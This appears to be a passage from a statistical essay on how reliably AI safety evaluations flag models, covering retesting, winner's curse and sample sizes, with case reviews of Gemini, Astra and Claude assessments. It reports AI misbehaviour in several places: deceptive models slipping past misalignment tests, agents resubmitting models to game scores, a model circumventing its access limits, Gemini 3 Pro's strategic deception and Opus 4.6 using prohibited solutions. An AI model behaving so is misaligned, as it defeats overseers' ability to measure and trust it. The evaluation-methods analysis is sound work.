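The released snapshot will have scored 4.5% on average, but on another set of fresh prompts it will average 8%.

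The best reply is that a pass still carries information if some snapshots really are better than others. Suppose training has truly repaired one snapshot in ten, lowering its failure rate to 3%. A repaired snapshot passes 96% of the time, so:

P(repaired | passed) = (0.1 × 0.96) / (0.1 × 0.96 + 0.9 × 0.069) ≈ 61%

Passing the test raises the probability that a snapshot is repaired from 10% to 61%. On average, the passing snapshot will still look worse on a fresh test, scoring 5.0% compared with 3.5% on the first. If it passes the fresh test too, the probability that it is repaired rises to about 96%. These figures are the same whether the first or the fifteenth snapshot passes, though a long run of failures would suggest that repaired snapshots are rarer than one in ten.

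The reply holds only if the test is used just to choose between snapshots. If failed tests also guide the training, unrepaired snapshots may learn to pass. If 90% of unrepaired snapshots passed, a pass would raise the probability of a real repair only from 10% to 11%.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the distinction with a man who offers a million pounds to the first person who can say a certain phrase in French. If people can't prepare, the winner probably speaks French, however many others tried first. But the winner may have used a translation program if a poster announced the phrase in advance. Selection alone may not be enough, according to the post. If 1% of candidate models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned.

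A reply to that post, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment, so training and testing are less distinct than the French example suggests. It agrees that what a developer leaves out of training determines how well the developer can measure alignment.

Staff who worked on the Claude Opus 4 assessment said they had not trained hard against it. When a test had strongly influenced training, they gave more weight to other tests. They had also tested early snapshots, and thought a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point. But they had not deliberately saved any test until the end. One of them agreed that much the same problem would arise if a developer kept retraining until its best attacks stopped working.

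### How well repair studies control for this

In the main experiment by Chen and colleagues, five agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks for each of ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The researchers kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents and saved it until the end. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark.

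For each failure, the researchers then chose the leading method with the best score on the hidden benchmark. Because they had now used that benchmark for selection, they used Petri for the final test. In Petri, one language model invents situations that might provoke the failure, and another grades the conversations. The chosen methods did better than the original models for almost every failure and conversation length.

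The gains on the benchmarks that the agents worked on are less trustworthy. Chen and colleagues warn that their best score is "biased upwards" because it is the highest of about 150 noisy results. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard errors above their shared true score. They also chose target models with the most room to improve on the benchmarks, which makes some regression to the mean likely.

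The deception results show how much the choice of test matters. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* highlights that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while human researchers, who could not revise their ideas after seeing results, closed 20%. On Petri's scale, where 1 is the safest score and 10 the worst, the reported method lowered the model's score from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the distance to a perfect score. The two scales are not directly comparable, partly because Petri grades the worst behaviour in a conversation, but the 85% is a poor guide to how the repaired model behaves in new situations.

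A method from the middle of the deception ranking scored 5.4 on Petri, slightly better than the reported method's 5.7, though the difference is well within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks or the small models may have reached a limit. Luck could also have helped some methods place near the top of the ranking.

Some agents tried to exploit that luck by submitting the same model again in the hope of a better score. The researchers classed 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods as cheating, and 26 of those used this tactic, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three methods for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported method.

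The check for damaged abilities was also weak. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. All ten still passed because the check usually missed drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The test was too small for a pass to show that the model had kept its abilities.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a broader danger, in which automated safety research looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues argue that benchmarks fixed in advance reduce this danger for failures that are easy to measure. How much they reduce it depends on the quality of the benchmarks and their graders.

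In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repaired four larger models, and some of their tests are more independent than others. Their system attacked each model, trained it on the successful attacks, and kept the version that improved most on a small validation test without losing too much on other measures. It then repeated the process with that version.

The researchers acknowledge that some validation prompts also appear in the final tests. One of these tests, H-CoT, attacks a model's written reasoning and had 50 requests in both validation and the final evaluation. For a Qwen model, the researchers kept a checkpoint that failed two of the 50 (4%) instead of a later one that failed four. The reported final failure rate is also 4%, so it adds little or no independent evidence.

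An earlier step in the same search may show regression to the mean. The researchers chose the training recipe with the lowest H-CoT failure rate, 16%, from three short trial runs. When they trained again with more data, the rate was 26%. A lucky first score could explain the rise, but Zheng and colleagues point out that the data mix and training length had also changed.

Better evidence comes from X-Teaming, an automated attack that adapts over several turns of conversation. The researchers did not use it to train or select the models. Its average success rate fell from 86% to 31%. Zheng and colleagues caution that comparisons of single runs do not establish statistical significance, but the test covered 159 harmful behaviours, enough to estimate the sampling error roughly. Even the smallest fall, from 64.8% to 43.4%, is about four times its standard error, so luck in the test is unlikely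 to explain it. With only one run, it is still unclear whether the same recipe would work as well if the model were trained again.

GPT-4o selected the attacks used for training and also graded the validation and final safety tests, so the repairs may be partly tuned to its grading errors.

Zheng and colleagues also tested models repaired with an earlier automated system from *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026). For one Ministral model, the system cut the success rate of attacks on the WildJailbreak test from 85.2% to 20.4%, but on X-Teaming the rate fell only from 100% to 95.6%. A developer who saw only the WildJailbreak result would have thought the repair far more general than it was.

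OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a fix tested with fewer controls. During internal use, a model designed to work for long periods got around the limits on its access to outside systems. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that can interrupt its work. It reports that improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, but gives no failure rates or comparison group. Because several things changed together, readers also can't tell how much the training contributed.

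OpenAI then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This mainly tested the monitor. It provides weaker evidence about the model, because OpenAI chose the situations for their bad outcomes and, as it notes, chance and imperfect reconstruction can prevent the same act from happening again. Replaying the situations the same number of times with the old version would provide the missing comparison.

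OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored limited access. The strength of this evidence depends on how many incidents the old version would be expected to cause in the same period. If it would have caused two on average, there would still be a 14% chance of seeing none.

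## What happened when developers looked again at flagged models?

Developers have published a handful of cases of examining a flagged model more closely. They usually followed the first test with a harder one, or with expert judgement, instead of repeating it. Sometimes they had released a new model or moved the threshold before the next result came out. So when the verdict changed, chance in the first test is only one possible reason.

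### Cyber alerts on Google's Gemini models

Google DeepMind sets a critical capability level above each of its alert thresholds. A model at that level could add to the risk of severe harm unless the company puts safeguards in place.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to cross the alert threshold for cyberattacks, followed by Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that works on several hypotheses in parallel. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges in a benchmark of the skills that a cyberattack requires. The company assessed both models more closely and concluded that neither had reached the critical level, but it added safeguards and began testing more often. Google ran its full set of tests on Deep Think because the two models differed so much, so Deep Think's alert did not confirm 2.5 Pro's.

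The next alert came in November 2025. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. The testers made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. The 2.5 models' score of six was higher than the four Deep Think had scored in August. Extra attempts might explain the difference, since they raise the chance of at least one success, or 2.5 Pro may have done better than Deep Think.

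Gemini 3 Pro used a shortcut that the testers had not intended on two of the 11 challenges. Google DeepMind's experts read the transcripts, judged that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, and counted them as solved. Without those two, the score would be nine, still well above the earlier models' six.

The testers then tried 13 newer challenges, each simulating a whole attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, so the company placed it above the alert threshold but below the critical level. The newer challenges are much harder, so this result is consistent with the earlier one. But 13 is a small sample, and Google called these results preliminary. If the challenges were a random sample of such attacks, a model that could complete 20% of such attacks would still fail all 13 challenges about 5.5% of the time.

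Google DeepMind also changed the framework that defines both lines, publishing version 3.0 in September 2025, between the releases of Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. Google had therefore changed the model, the hardest test and the framework between the two alerts.

Because of this alert, Google did extra cyber testing on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google reported in the model's card that 3.1 Pro was more capable than 3 Pro and had also reached the alert threshold, but remained below the critical level. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* reproduces the passage.

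Google used different wording for Gemini 4 Argon. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company could not rule out that the model, without its safeguards, was "approaching" the critical level for cyberattacks. This is a weaker statement than being unable to rule out that the model had reached that level.

These models were becoming more capable, so a working test should produce repeated alerts. The alerts are not evidence that the test gives the same model the same result twice. To check this, Google would have to rerun the 12 challenges on an old model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same number of attempts.

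### A biological alert that went away and came back

Deep Think also crossed the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In August 2025, Google DeepMind judged that the model gave real help with some stages of some routes to harm, and that more study was needed to determine whether it had reached the critical level. In the meantime, the company released Deep Think with additional safeguards. By November, it had concluded from further analysis that the model had not reached the critical level.

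This is a second look at the same model. But the company announced the conclusion without presenting the evidence alongside it, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts collected new results or reinterpreted the old ones.

Gemini 3 Pro did not cross the alert threshold. This is unlikely to be because it had less knowledge than Deep Think. It scored significantly higher than earlier models on LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology, with a notable gain over Deep Think on questions about cloning DNA. Its score on a virology troubleshooting test did not change significantly.

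The change in the threshold is a better explanation. In August, the critical level referred to a substantial increase in the ability of someone with few resources to cause mass casualties. By November, it referred to additional expected harm "at severe scale" and covered people with low to medium resources. Google DeepMind described the new framework as better calibrated to real-world harm. The new wording is broader in one respect, because it includes better-resourced attackers, so the text alone does not show that the threshold rose.

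The evidence had changed too. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google considered early results from a randomised trial in which novices did physical laboratory work with help from language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with only the internet. It also ran its full assessment on a slightly earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and only limited extra tests on the final one. To separate the effects of the model and the framework, Google would need to run the November assessment on Deep Think or the August one on Gemini 3 Pro.

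The concern arose again with Argon. According to the summary thezvi quotes, Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the critical level for biological information.

### OpenAI's Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the company's Critical level for cyber capabilities. A model is at this level if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High.

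The flag was based on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. OpenAI called the evaluations preliminary, but it acted on them without waiting for confirmation. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. It also planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model.

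On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level. This is stronger confirmation of the August flag if OpenAI used results from new tests, especially by outside organisations, because those would be largely independent of the first ones. A second reading of the August results would share any errors in them. Astra was still in development in August, so the model that OpenAI classified in September may have been more capable than the one it first tested.

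Deep Think and Astra started from nearly the same position but ended up on opposite sides of the threshold. A developer may be unable to rule out a dangerous capability because the model did very well on the tests, or because the tests are too weak to be conclusive. Google DeepMind adds a safety margin to allow for the limits of its tests and its understanding of the threats. A company that does this should expect to clear some of its flags later, even if it was right to raise them.

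### Claude Opus 4.6 and the leaked answers

Flags can also apply to individual answers. BrowseComp is a capability test in which a model searches the web for hard-to-find facts. After Anthropic published Claude Opus 4.6's results, it improved its system for detecting cheating. The improved system flagged 11 more answers from a set-up in which several copies of the model worked together. The model had reached these answers in ways the test did not intend. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company blocked the leaked material and reran the 11 problems. Eight answers were still correct, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

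If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, the score would have fallen by about 0.9 points, not 0.24. The rerun shows that the model could solve most of these problems without the leaks. The detection system may still have been right, since it flagged how the model got its first answers. The three failures do not prove that the model had depended on the leaks, because a model that solves about 87% of problems would be expected to miss one or two of any 11 by chance.

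Anthropic handled a similar discovery differently when a single copy of the model did the searching. The system flagged three more answers, and the company marked them wrong without a rerun. Google counted Gemini 3 Pro's shortcuts as successes, which is the cautious choice on a dangerous-capability test, though on a test used to advertise a model's abilities it is more cautious to remove them.

### Asking the staff again

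Anthropic also had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, a threshold that triggers further safety requirements. The model had exceeded the limits on most of the automated tests designed to rule this out. On one suite of research tasks with a limit of 0.6, Opus 4.5 had scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612. On another task, which asks a model to speed up machine-learning code, Opus 4.6's best speed-up was 190 times with the standard scaffold and 427 times with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a speed-up of 300 times represents about 40 hours of expert work, so testing with the second scaffold raised the model's result above that level and made it appear more capable.

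The decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Several of the five positive answers seemed inconsistent with the same people's other survey answers. For example, someone might expect the model to replace a researcher but doubt that it could handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five. Each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or was more pessimistic on reflection. The company reported the result as 0 of 16.

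Anthropic had good reason to check these answers, but it describes contacting only the people who gave them. Such a follow-up can lower the count but not raise it. If two of the 11 who answered "unlikely" had been picturing a harder threshold, and would have changed their minds when asked, the result would have been 2 of 16. Regression to the mean also tends to lower the count, because the company chose the five for their unusual answers. They may also have felt some pressure to reconsider when their employer contacted them. Asking all 16 again, in the same words, would have avoided most of these problems.

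The revised answers probably made little practical difference. Anthropic had not set a cutoff for the survey, and it expected a model at the threshold to receive many positive answers across most kinds of work. It called its conclusion more tenuous than for any previous model. As a precaution, it also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as the threshold would have required, and it already applied the required level of security.

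### Virology tests with a moving limit

Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's first model to cross the lower thresholds on all six computational biology tasks. In a more demanding test, experts with PhD-level training wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders counted the critical failures, out of a possible 18, in protocols written with the model's help. Fewer failures mean the model is more helpful and therefore more worrying.

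| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |

In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning. After more analysis and advice from experts, it lowered the limit to 1.8, so a model now has to be much more helpful to raise concern. The change did not alter any of these three results, because none of the averages was below the old limit, but it widened Opus 4.5's margin from 1.1 failures to 3.8.

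Anthropic gave Opus 4.6's slightly weaker result as one reason for concluding that the model had not reached the next danger threshold for biology. But the more time a trial allowed, the fewer failures it had. Anthropic acknowledges that the different conditions may explain some of the differences in results. With one trial per model, nobody can separate the effect of an extra day from that of the model.

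A flag can nearly disappear when a score falls just short of a fixed threshold, as happened on a task about acquiring and producing influenza virus. Anthropic took the best score from five attempts and counted anything above 0.8 as crossing the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0.89 and Opus 4.5 had scored 0.845, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.79. Anthropic sensibly treated this score as at the threshold and released the model with the corresponding safeguards. On a similar task with a coronavirus, all three models scored between 0.88 and 0.912.

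### Behaviour that testers found again

When a model is flagged for bad behaviour rather than a capability, a second review may uphold the finding and change only how much it matters. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind's experts reviewed the evaluations and accepted that deceptive behaviour could occasionally affect users, but considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its own situation. It had passed one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 situational awareness challenges, the same totals as Deep Think.

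This review did not retest the model, and its reassuring conclusion depended on the model's limited capabilities. Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching a level of stealth and situational awareness at which it might evade human oversight. Google would therefore need a different argument to offer reassurance about a similar finding of deception in Argon.

Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 consistently used solutions that the instructions prohibited on two parts of the code-speeding task. A Claude-based analysis of the results found this problem, which staff had already reported for Opus 4.5 after reading transcripts by hand. Anthropic runs each test in this group 30 times, so one odd run is unlikely to explain the finding. A quirk of one checkpoint or a misreading by one reviewer is also unlikely to explain it, because both the model and the detection method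 had changed. The task itself may encourage the behaviour, and neither change would reveal that.

### Why the cases do not give a persistence rate

The table brings the cases together. "Changed" means changed between the first result and the second look.

| Case | First result | Second look | What had changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think, cyber | Both crossed the alert threshold | Closer assessment of each | Depth of the assessment | Critical level not met |
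| Gemini 3 Pro, cyber | Crossed the alert threshold, 11 of 12 solved | 13 harder challenges | Test | None solved, critical level not met |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, cyber | Gemini 3 Pro had crossed the alert threshold | Additional tests | Model | Alert threshold reached again, critical level not met |
| Gemini 4 Argon, cyber | Earlier models had crossed the alert threshold | Assessment of the new model | Model and framework version | Possibly approaching the critical level |
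| Deep Think, biology and chemistry | Critical level possible | Further analysis | Analysis, and possibly the evidence | Critical level not met |
| Gemini 3 Pro, biology and chemistry | Deep Think had crossed the alert threshold | Assessment of the new model | Model, evidence and threshold | Alert threshold not reached |
| Astra, cyber | Critical level possible | Decision 25 days later | Possibly the model and the tests | Critical |
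| Opus 4.6, web search | 11 answers flagged | Problems run again | Leaks removed | 8 still correct |
| Opus 4.6, research automation | 5 of 16 staff said likely or already possible | Those five asked again | Understanding of the question, or opinion | Reported as 0 of 16 |
| Opus 4.6, biology | Crossed limits on six automated tasks | Trial with experts | Test | Next danger threshold not met |
| Gemini 3 Pro, deception | Outside testers found a tendency to deceive | Internal review | Reviewers | Finding accepted, severe harm thought unlikely |
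| Opus 4.5 and 4.6, prohibited solutions | Found in Opus 4.5 | Analysis of Opus 4.6 | Model and method of detection | Found again |

Only two of these cases include both a developer's suspicion that a model had reached a critical level and a later verdict on the same question for the same named model. Google concluded that Deep Think had not reached that level for biology and chemistry, while OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached it for cyber. If these two cases were a random sample, the estimated share of suspicions later confirmed would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 99%.

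Companies publish the cases that bear on a release, so the published cases are not a random sample. A model whose alarming score disappeared in a rerun may never appear in a report, and neither may one that the developer retrained until the score fell. First results are sometimes selected too. For many dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic reports the snapshot of the model that scored highest. This makes it less likely to miss a danger, but it also produces more flags that would not recur if the same snapshot were tested again.

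In most cases, the company that built the model also ran the tests, set the threshold and judged the result. Google DeepMind also used outside testers and reported that their results were consistent with its own, but the public has only Google's account of this comparison. Several second reviews raised less concern than the first. An impartial tester using cautious thresholds would get this pattern, but so would a company that wanted to release its model.

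A high persistence rate could also be uninformative. Opus 4.6 exceeded the limits on most of Anthropic's automated research tests, and the company plans to stop using many of them because they no longer help rule anything out. Once every new model exceeds a test's limit, every flag from that test will persist on retesting, but the flags will not distinguish one model from another.

The published cases also include no group of unflagged models that a developer retested, so even if developers looked again at a hundred more flagged models, there would be no baseline for the persistence rate.

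## How much retesting does it take to confirm or clear a flag?

Since nobody has measured how often flags persist, a developer planning a retest has to start from the test's own error rates. Suppose a test flags 5% of sound models by chance and catches 80% of bad ones, where a bad model is one whose true failure rate is above the level the developer can accept. If a tester runs it on 20 sound models:

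P(at least one false flag) = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If the developer acts only after a second flag from an independent test, each sound model's risk of a false alarm falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and the risk for the whole group falls to about 5%. But both tests flag a bad model only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so the share of bad models missed rises from 20% to 36%.

A developer can avoid this loss by lowering the line on the first test and making the retest longer. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread for sound and bad models, a line low enough to flag 20% of sound models will catch 95% of bad ones. A retest with about 2.5 times as many prompts can then catch 95% of bad models while flagging only 1% of sound ones.

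| Rule for confirming a flag | Bad models caught | Chance of at least one false flag among 20 sound models |
|---|---|---|
| One flag from one test | 80% | 64% |
| A flag from either of two tests | 96% | 87% |
| Flags from both of two tests | 64% | 5% |
| A low line first, then the longer retest | 90% | 4% |

The last rule costs more, because on average four of the 20 sound models go on to the longer retest instead of one.

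### How likely a flagged model is to be bad

The answer also depends on the base rate, the share of all tested models that are bad. If it is 5%, then for the original test:

P(bad | one flag) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 46%

P(bad | two independent flags) = (0.05 × 0.64) / (0.05 × 0.64 + 0.95 × 0.0025) ≈ 93%

| Share of models that are bad | After one flag | After two independent flags | After a flag and then a pass |
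|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 3% |
| 5% | 46% | 93% | 15% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% | 46% |

The last column shows why one pass is weak grounds for clearing a model. At a base rate of 5%, a model that fails the first test and passes the second is still three times as likely to be bad as a model picked at random. Developers rarely know the base rate, so it helps to repeat the calculation with a low and a high guess.

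The 93% figure holds only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Suppose the grader always misreads the style of 3% of sound models, and chance accounts for the rest of the 5% false alarm rate. The misread models get a second flag every time, so a model flagged twice is only 53% likely to be bad, barely more than a model flagged once. If the grader always misreads 1% of sound models instead, the probability after two flags is 74%, and a third flag from the same grader doesn't raise it.

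### Testing against the level that matters

In the 20-model example, most flagged models passed the retest but were still worse than average. A retest is more useful if the developer uses it to estimate the true rate and compares that rate with the level at which they would act.

Suppose a flagged model fails 8% of the fresh prompts in its retest. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for three test lengths and compares each interval with two possible levels.

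| Fresh prompts | Failures | 95% interval for the true rate | Above 6%? | Below 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16 | 5.0% to 12.6% | Unclear | Unclear |
| 600 | 48 | 6.1% to 10.4% | Yes, barely | Unclear |
| 2,000 | 160 | 6.9% to 9.3% | Yes | Yes |

A developer whose threshold for acting is 6% could confirm the flag after 600 prompts, while one whose threshold is 10% would need 2,000 prompts to clear the same model.

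These are Wilson intervals, one of the methods that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends. The more common method takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results approximately follow the normal distribution. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the common method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For 16 failures in 200, it gives 4.2% to 11.8%, which puts the highest plausible failure rate too low.

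The 600-prompt result needed some luck. A model with a true rate of exactly 8% would show enough failures to confirm a rate above 6% only about half the time with 600 prompts, and about a quarter of the time with 200. For an 80% chance of confirmation, the number of prompts is:

n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the level that matters and p₁ is the model's true rate. If p₀ is 6% and p₁ is 8%, n is about 1,200. Halving the gap would roughly quadruple n.

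For tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing, Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* suggests, as a rough guide, at least 100 distinct items for complex evaluations with several turns of conversation and at least 1,000 for simpler, single-turn ones. At a measured failure rate of 8%, 100 items give an interval of 4.1% to 15.0% and 1,000 give 6.5% to 9.8%, so only the larger test could show that the rate is above 6%.

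An outlier flag also depends on how the other models do. If the flagged model's true rate is 8% and a peer's is 5%, a tester who gives them different prompts needs about 1,060 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving both models the same prompts reduces this to about 540 if their results have a correlation of 0.5. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular evaluations, though safety tests may differ.

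That article summarises *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper by an Anthropic researcher. The paper gives the general sample-size formula and concludes from an example that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. In the example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, but that figure is based on an arithmetic slip. On the stated assumptions, the variance of the difference is 1/12, not 1/9, so 727 questions would be enough.

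### Probabilities instead of a yes or no

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends Bayesian methods for scores close to a fixed threshold. These methods start with a probability for every possible true rate (the prior) and update those probabilities with the results.

If every failure rate is considered equally likely before the retest, 16 failures in 200 prompts make it 90% likely that the model's true rate is above 6%. If the prior is instead the spread of true rates in the 20-model example, the probability falls to 72%, because few of those models have rates above 6%. Adding the flagged model's first result, 20 failures in 200, raises it to 97%. The prior already corrects the first result for the winner's curse, as long as the assumed spread is about right. Bayesian analysis also allows partial pooling,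 in which the estimates for each model or test draw on results from related ones, much as in shrinkage.

Luettgau and colleagues designed the method partly for tests with fewer than 20 results, where each result is expensive. They treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which would be a risky rule for clearing a flag. A model that fails one of ten prompts has an interval of about 2% to 40%, which would contain the interval of almost any well-behaved model because the test was so short. To clear a flag, the model's whole interval should lie below the level that matters.

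### New prompts or more runs

Adding prompts raises a test's reliability according to the Spearman-Brown formula. If a test has reliability r, a version k times as long has:

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the 20-model example, reliability rises from 0.63 with 200 prompts to about 0.83 with 600 and 0.94 with 2,000. The formula also fits the mental-health study of nine chatbots, where the correlation rose from 0.75 for one conversation to 0.9 for the average of three.

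In that study, the added conversations were repeats with the same simulated users, so the 0.9 describes how well scores on those users repeat. To predict how well scores would agree on a fresh set of prompts, the formula needs added prompts that are new and of the same kind. Running the old ones again leaves one source of error in place, as Miller shows by splitting the variance of a score in two:

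variance of the score = (variance between prompts + variance within prompts / K) / n

Here n is the number of prompts and K is the number of runs of each. The variance between prompts arises because some prompts are more likely than others to make the model fail. The variance within prompts arises because the model can respond differently to the same prompt. Running each prompt more times reduces only the within-prompt part.

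An earlier invented model always refused 80% of the prompts and was equally likely to refuse or comply with the other 20%. Its variance is 0.04 between prompts and 0.05 within them, which gives these errors for its failure rate of 10%:

| Design | Total responses | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, once each | 200 | 2.12 points |
| 200 prompts, 5 times each | 1,000 | 1.58 points |
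| 200 prompts, 100 times each | 20,000 | 1.42 points |
| 1,000 prompts, once each | 1,000 | 0.95 points |

One response to each of 1,000 prompts gives a better estimate than 100 responses to each of 200 prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of prompts, from prediction noise, which comes from variation in a model's responses to the same prompt.

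*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for agents and recommends more tasks with fewer attempts at each. It uses the intraclass correlation to measure how much of the variation in scores comes from stable differences between tasks. Two of its illustrative evaluations have 73% accuracy but correlations of 0.66 and 0.30. By the formula above, making five attempts at each task instead of one would cut the variance of the score by 27% in the first case and 56% in the second. Reruns are therefore most useful when an agent is inconsistent or new tasks are too expensive to build.

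Repeated runs are also the right choice if the developer only wants to know how the model behaves on those particular prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, meaning performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Likewise, a flagged model may be clearly worse than its peers on 200 prompts without good evidence that it is worse on similar prompts.

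NIST recommends that evaluators state which of the two they are measuring. It tested its methods on 22 AI models and found that a mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability, gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. The extra precision depends on more assumptions about the data. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a separate draft guide, which was open for public comment until 31 March 2026.

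Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise. His example is a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Temperature 0 removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between them, because the model now gets each question either always right or always wrong. The total variance is the same as for one run at temperature 1, but more runs can no longer reduce it.

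### Prompts that resemble each other

Two thousand prompts give less information than 2,000 independent ones if many are versions of the same request. The standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, was 3.05 times as large when Miller allowed for related questions. The test's roughly 9,600 questions gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, the same adjustment raised the standard error by only 10%.

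For groups of m prompts whose results have a correlation of ρ with each other, the equivalent number of independent prompts is:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If a tester writes 200 harmful requests in ten wordings each, and results for wordings of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 prompts give about as much information as 364 independent prompts. The confidence interval for a measured rate of 8% widens from 6.9%–9.3% to about 5.6%–11.2%, so the tester can no longer conclude that the rate is above 6% or that it is below 10%.

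The usual correction is also unreliable when there are few groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave accurate intervals at every test size.

### Stopping early

Testers can save money by checking results as they arrive and stopping once the answer looks clear, but this raises the error rate. If a model's true rate is exactly at the threshold and the tester computes a 95% interval after each of five equal batches, there is about a 14% chance that at least one interval will wrongly exclude the true rate. With ten batches, the chance is about 19%. Testers can correct for this by fixing the number of checks in advance and dividing the 5% error allowance among them, for example by using 99% intervals for five checks.

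Other methods let the tester check the result after every response. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses confidence limits designed to hold at every sample size at once, and stops testing when both limits are on the same side of the permitted failure rate. At 95% confidence, the limits are about 12 percentage points either side of the measured rate after 200 responses and 4 points after 2,000. If the measured rate stayed at 8%, the tester would need about 7,900 responses to confirm that the true rate was above 6%. The limits are this wide partly because they allow for the largest possible variance, which occurs at a failure rate of 50%.

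A tool from AISI stops testing once the estimate is precise enough, whether that estimate is above or below a threshold. This makes it less likely that testing stops on a lucky result. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested the tool in nine settings, most with 200 items and ten planned runs of each. The tool cut the number of runs by 57% to 97%, and overall scores changed by an average of 0.6 points.

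The tool would need different settings for most retests. In those trials, its target width for the interval was 5 points, which is too wide to distinguish 8% from 6%. It can also stop before reaching the target width if the interval has almost stopped narrowing. For success rates below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop, so that it does not miss a model that occasionally succeeds at a dangerous task. The nine trials did not test this safeguard, because the lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately.

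### Three successes in ten, then six

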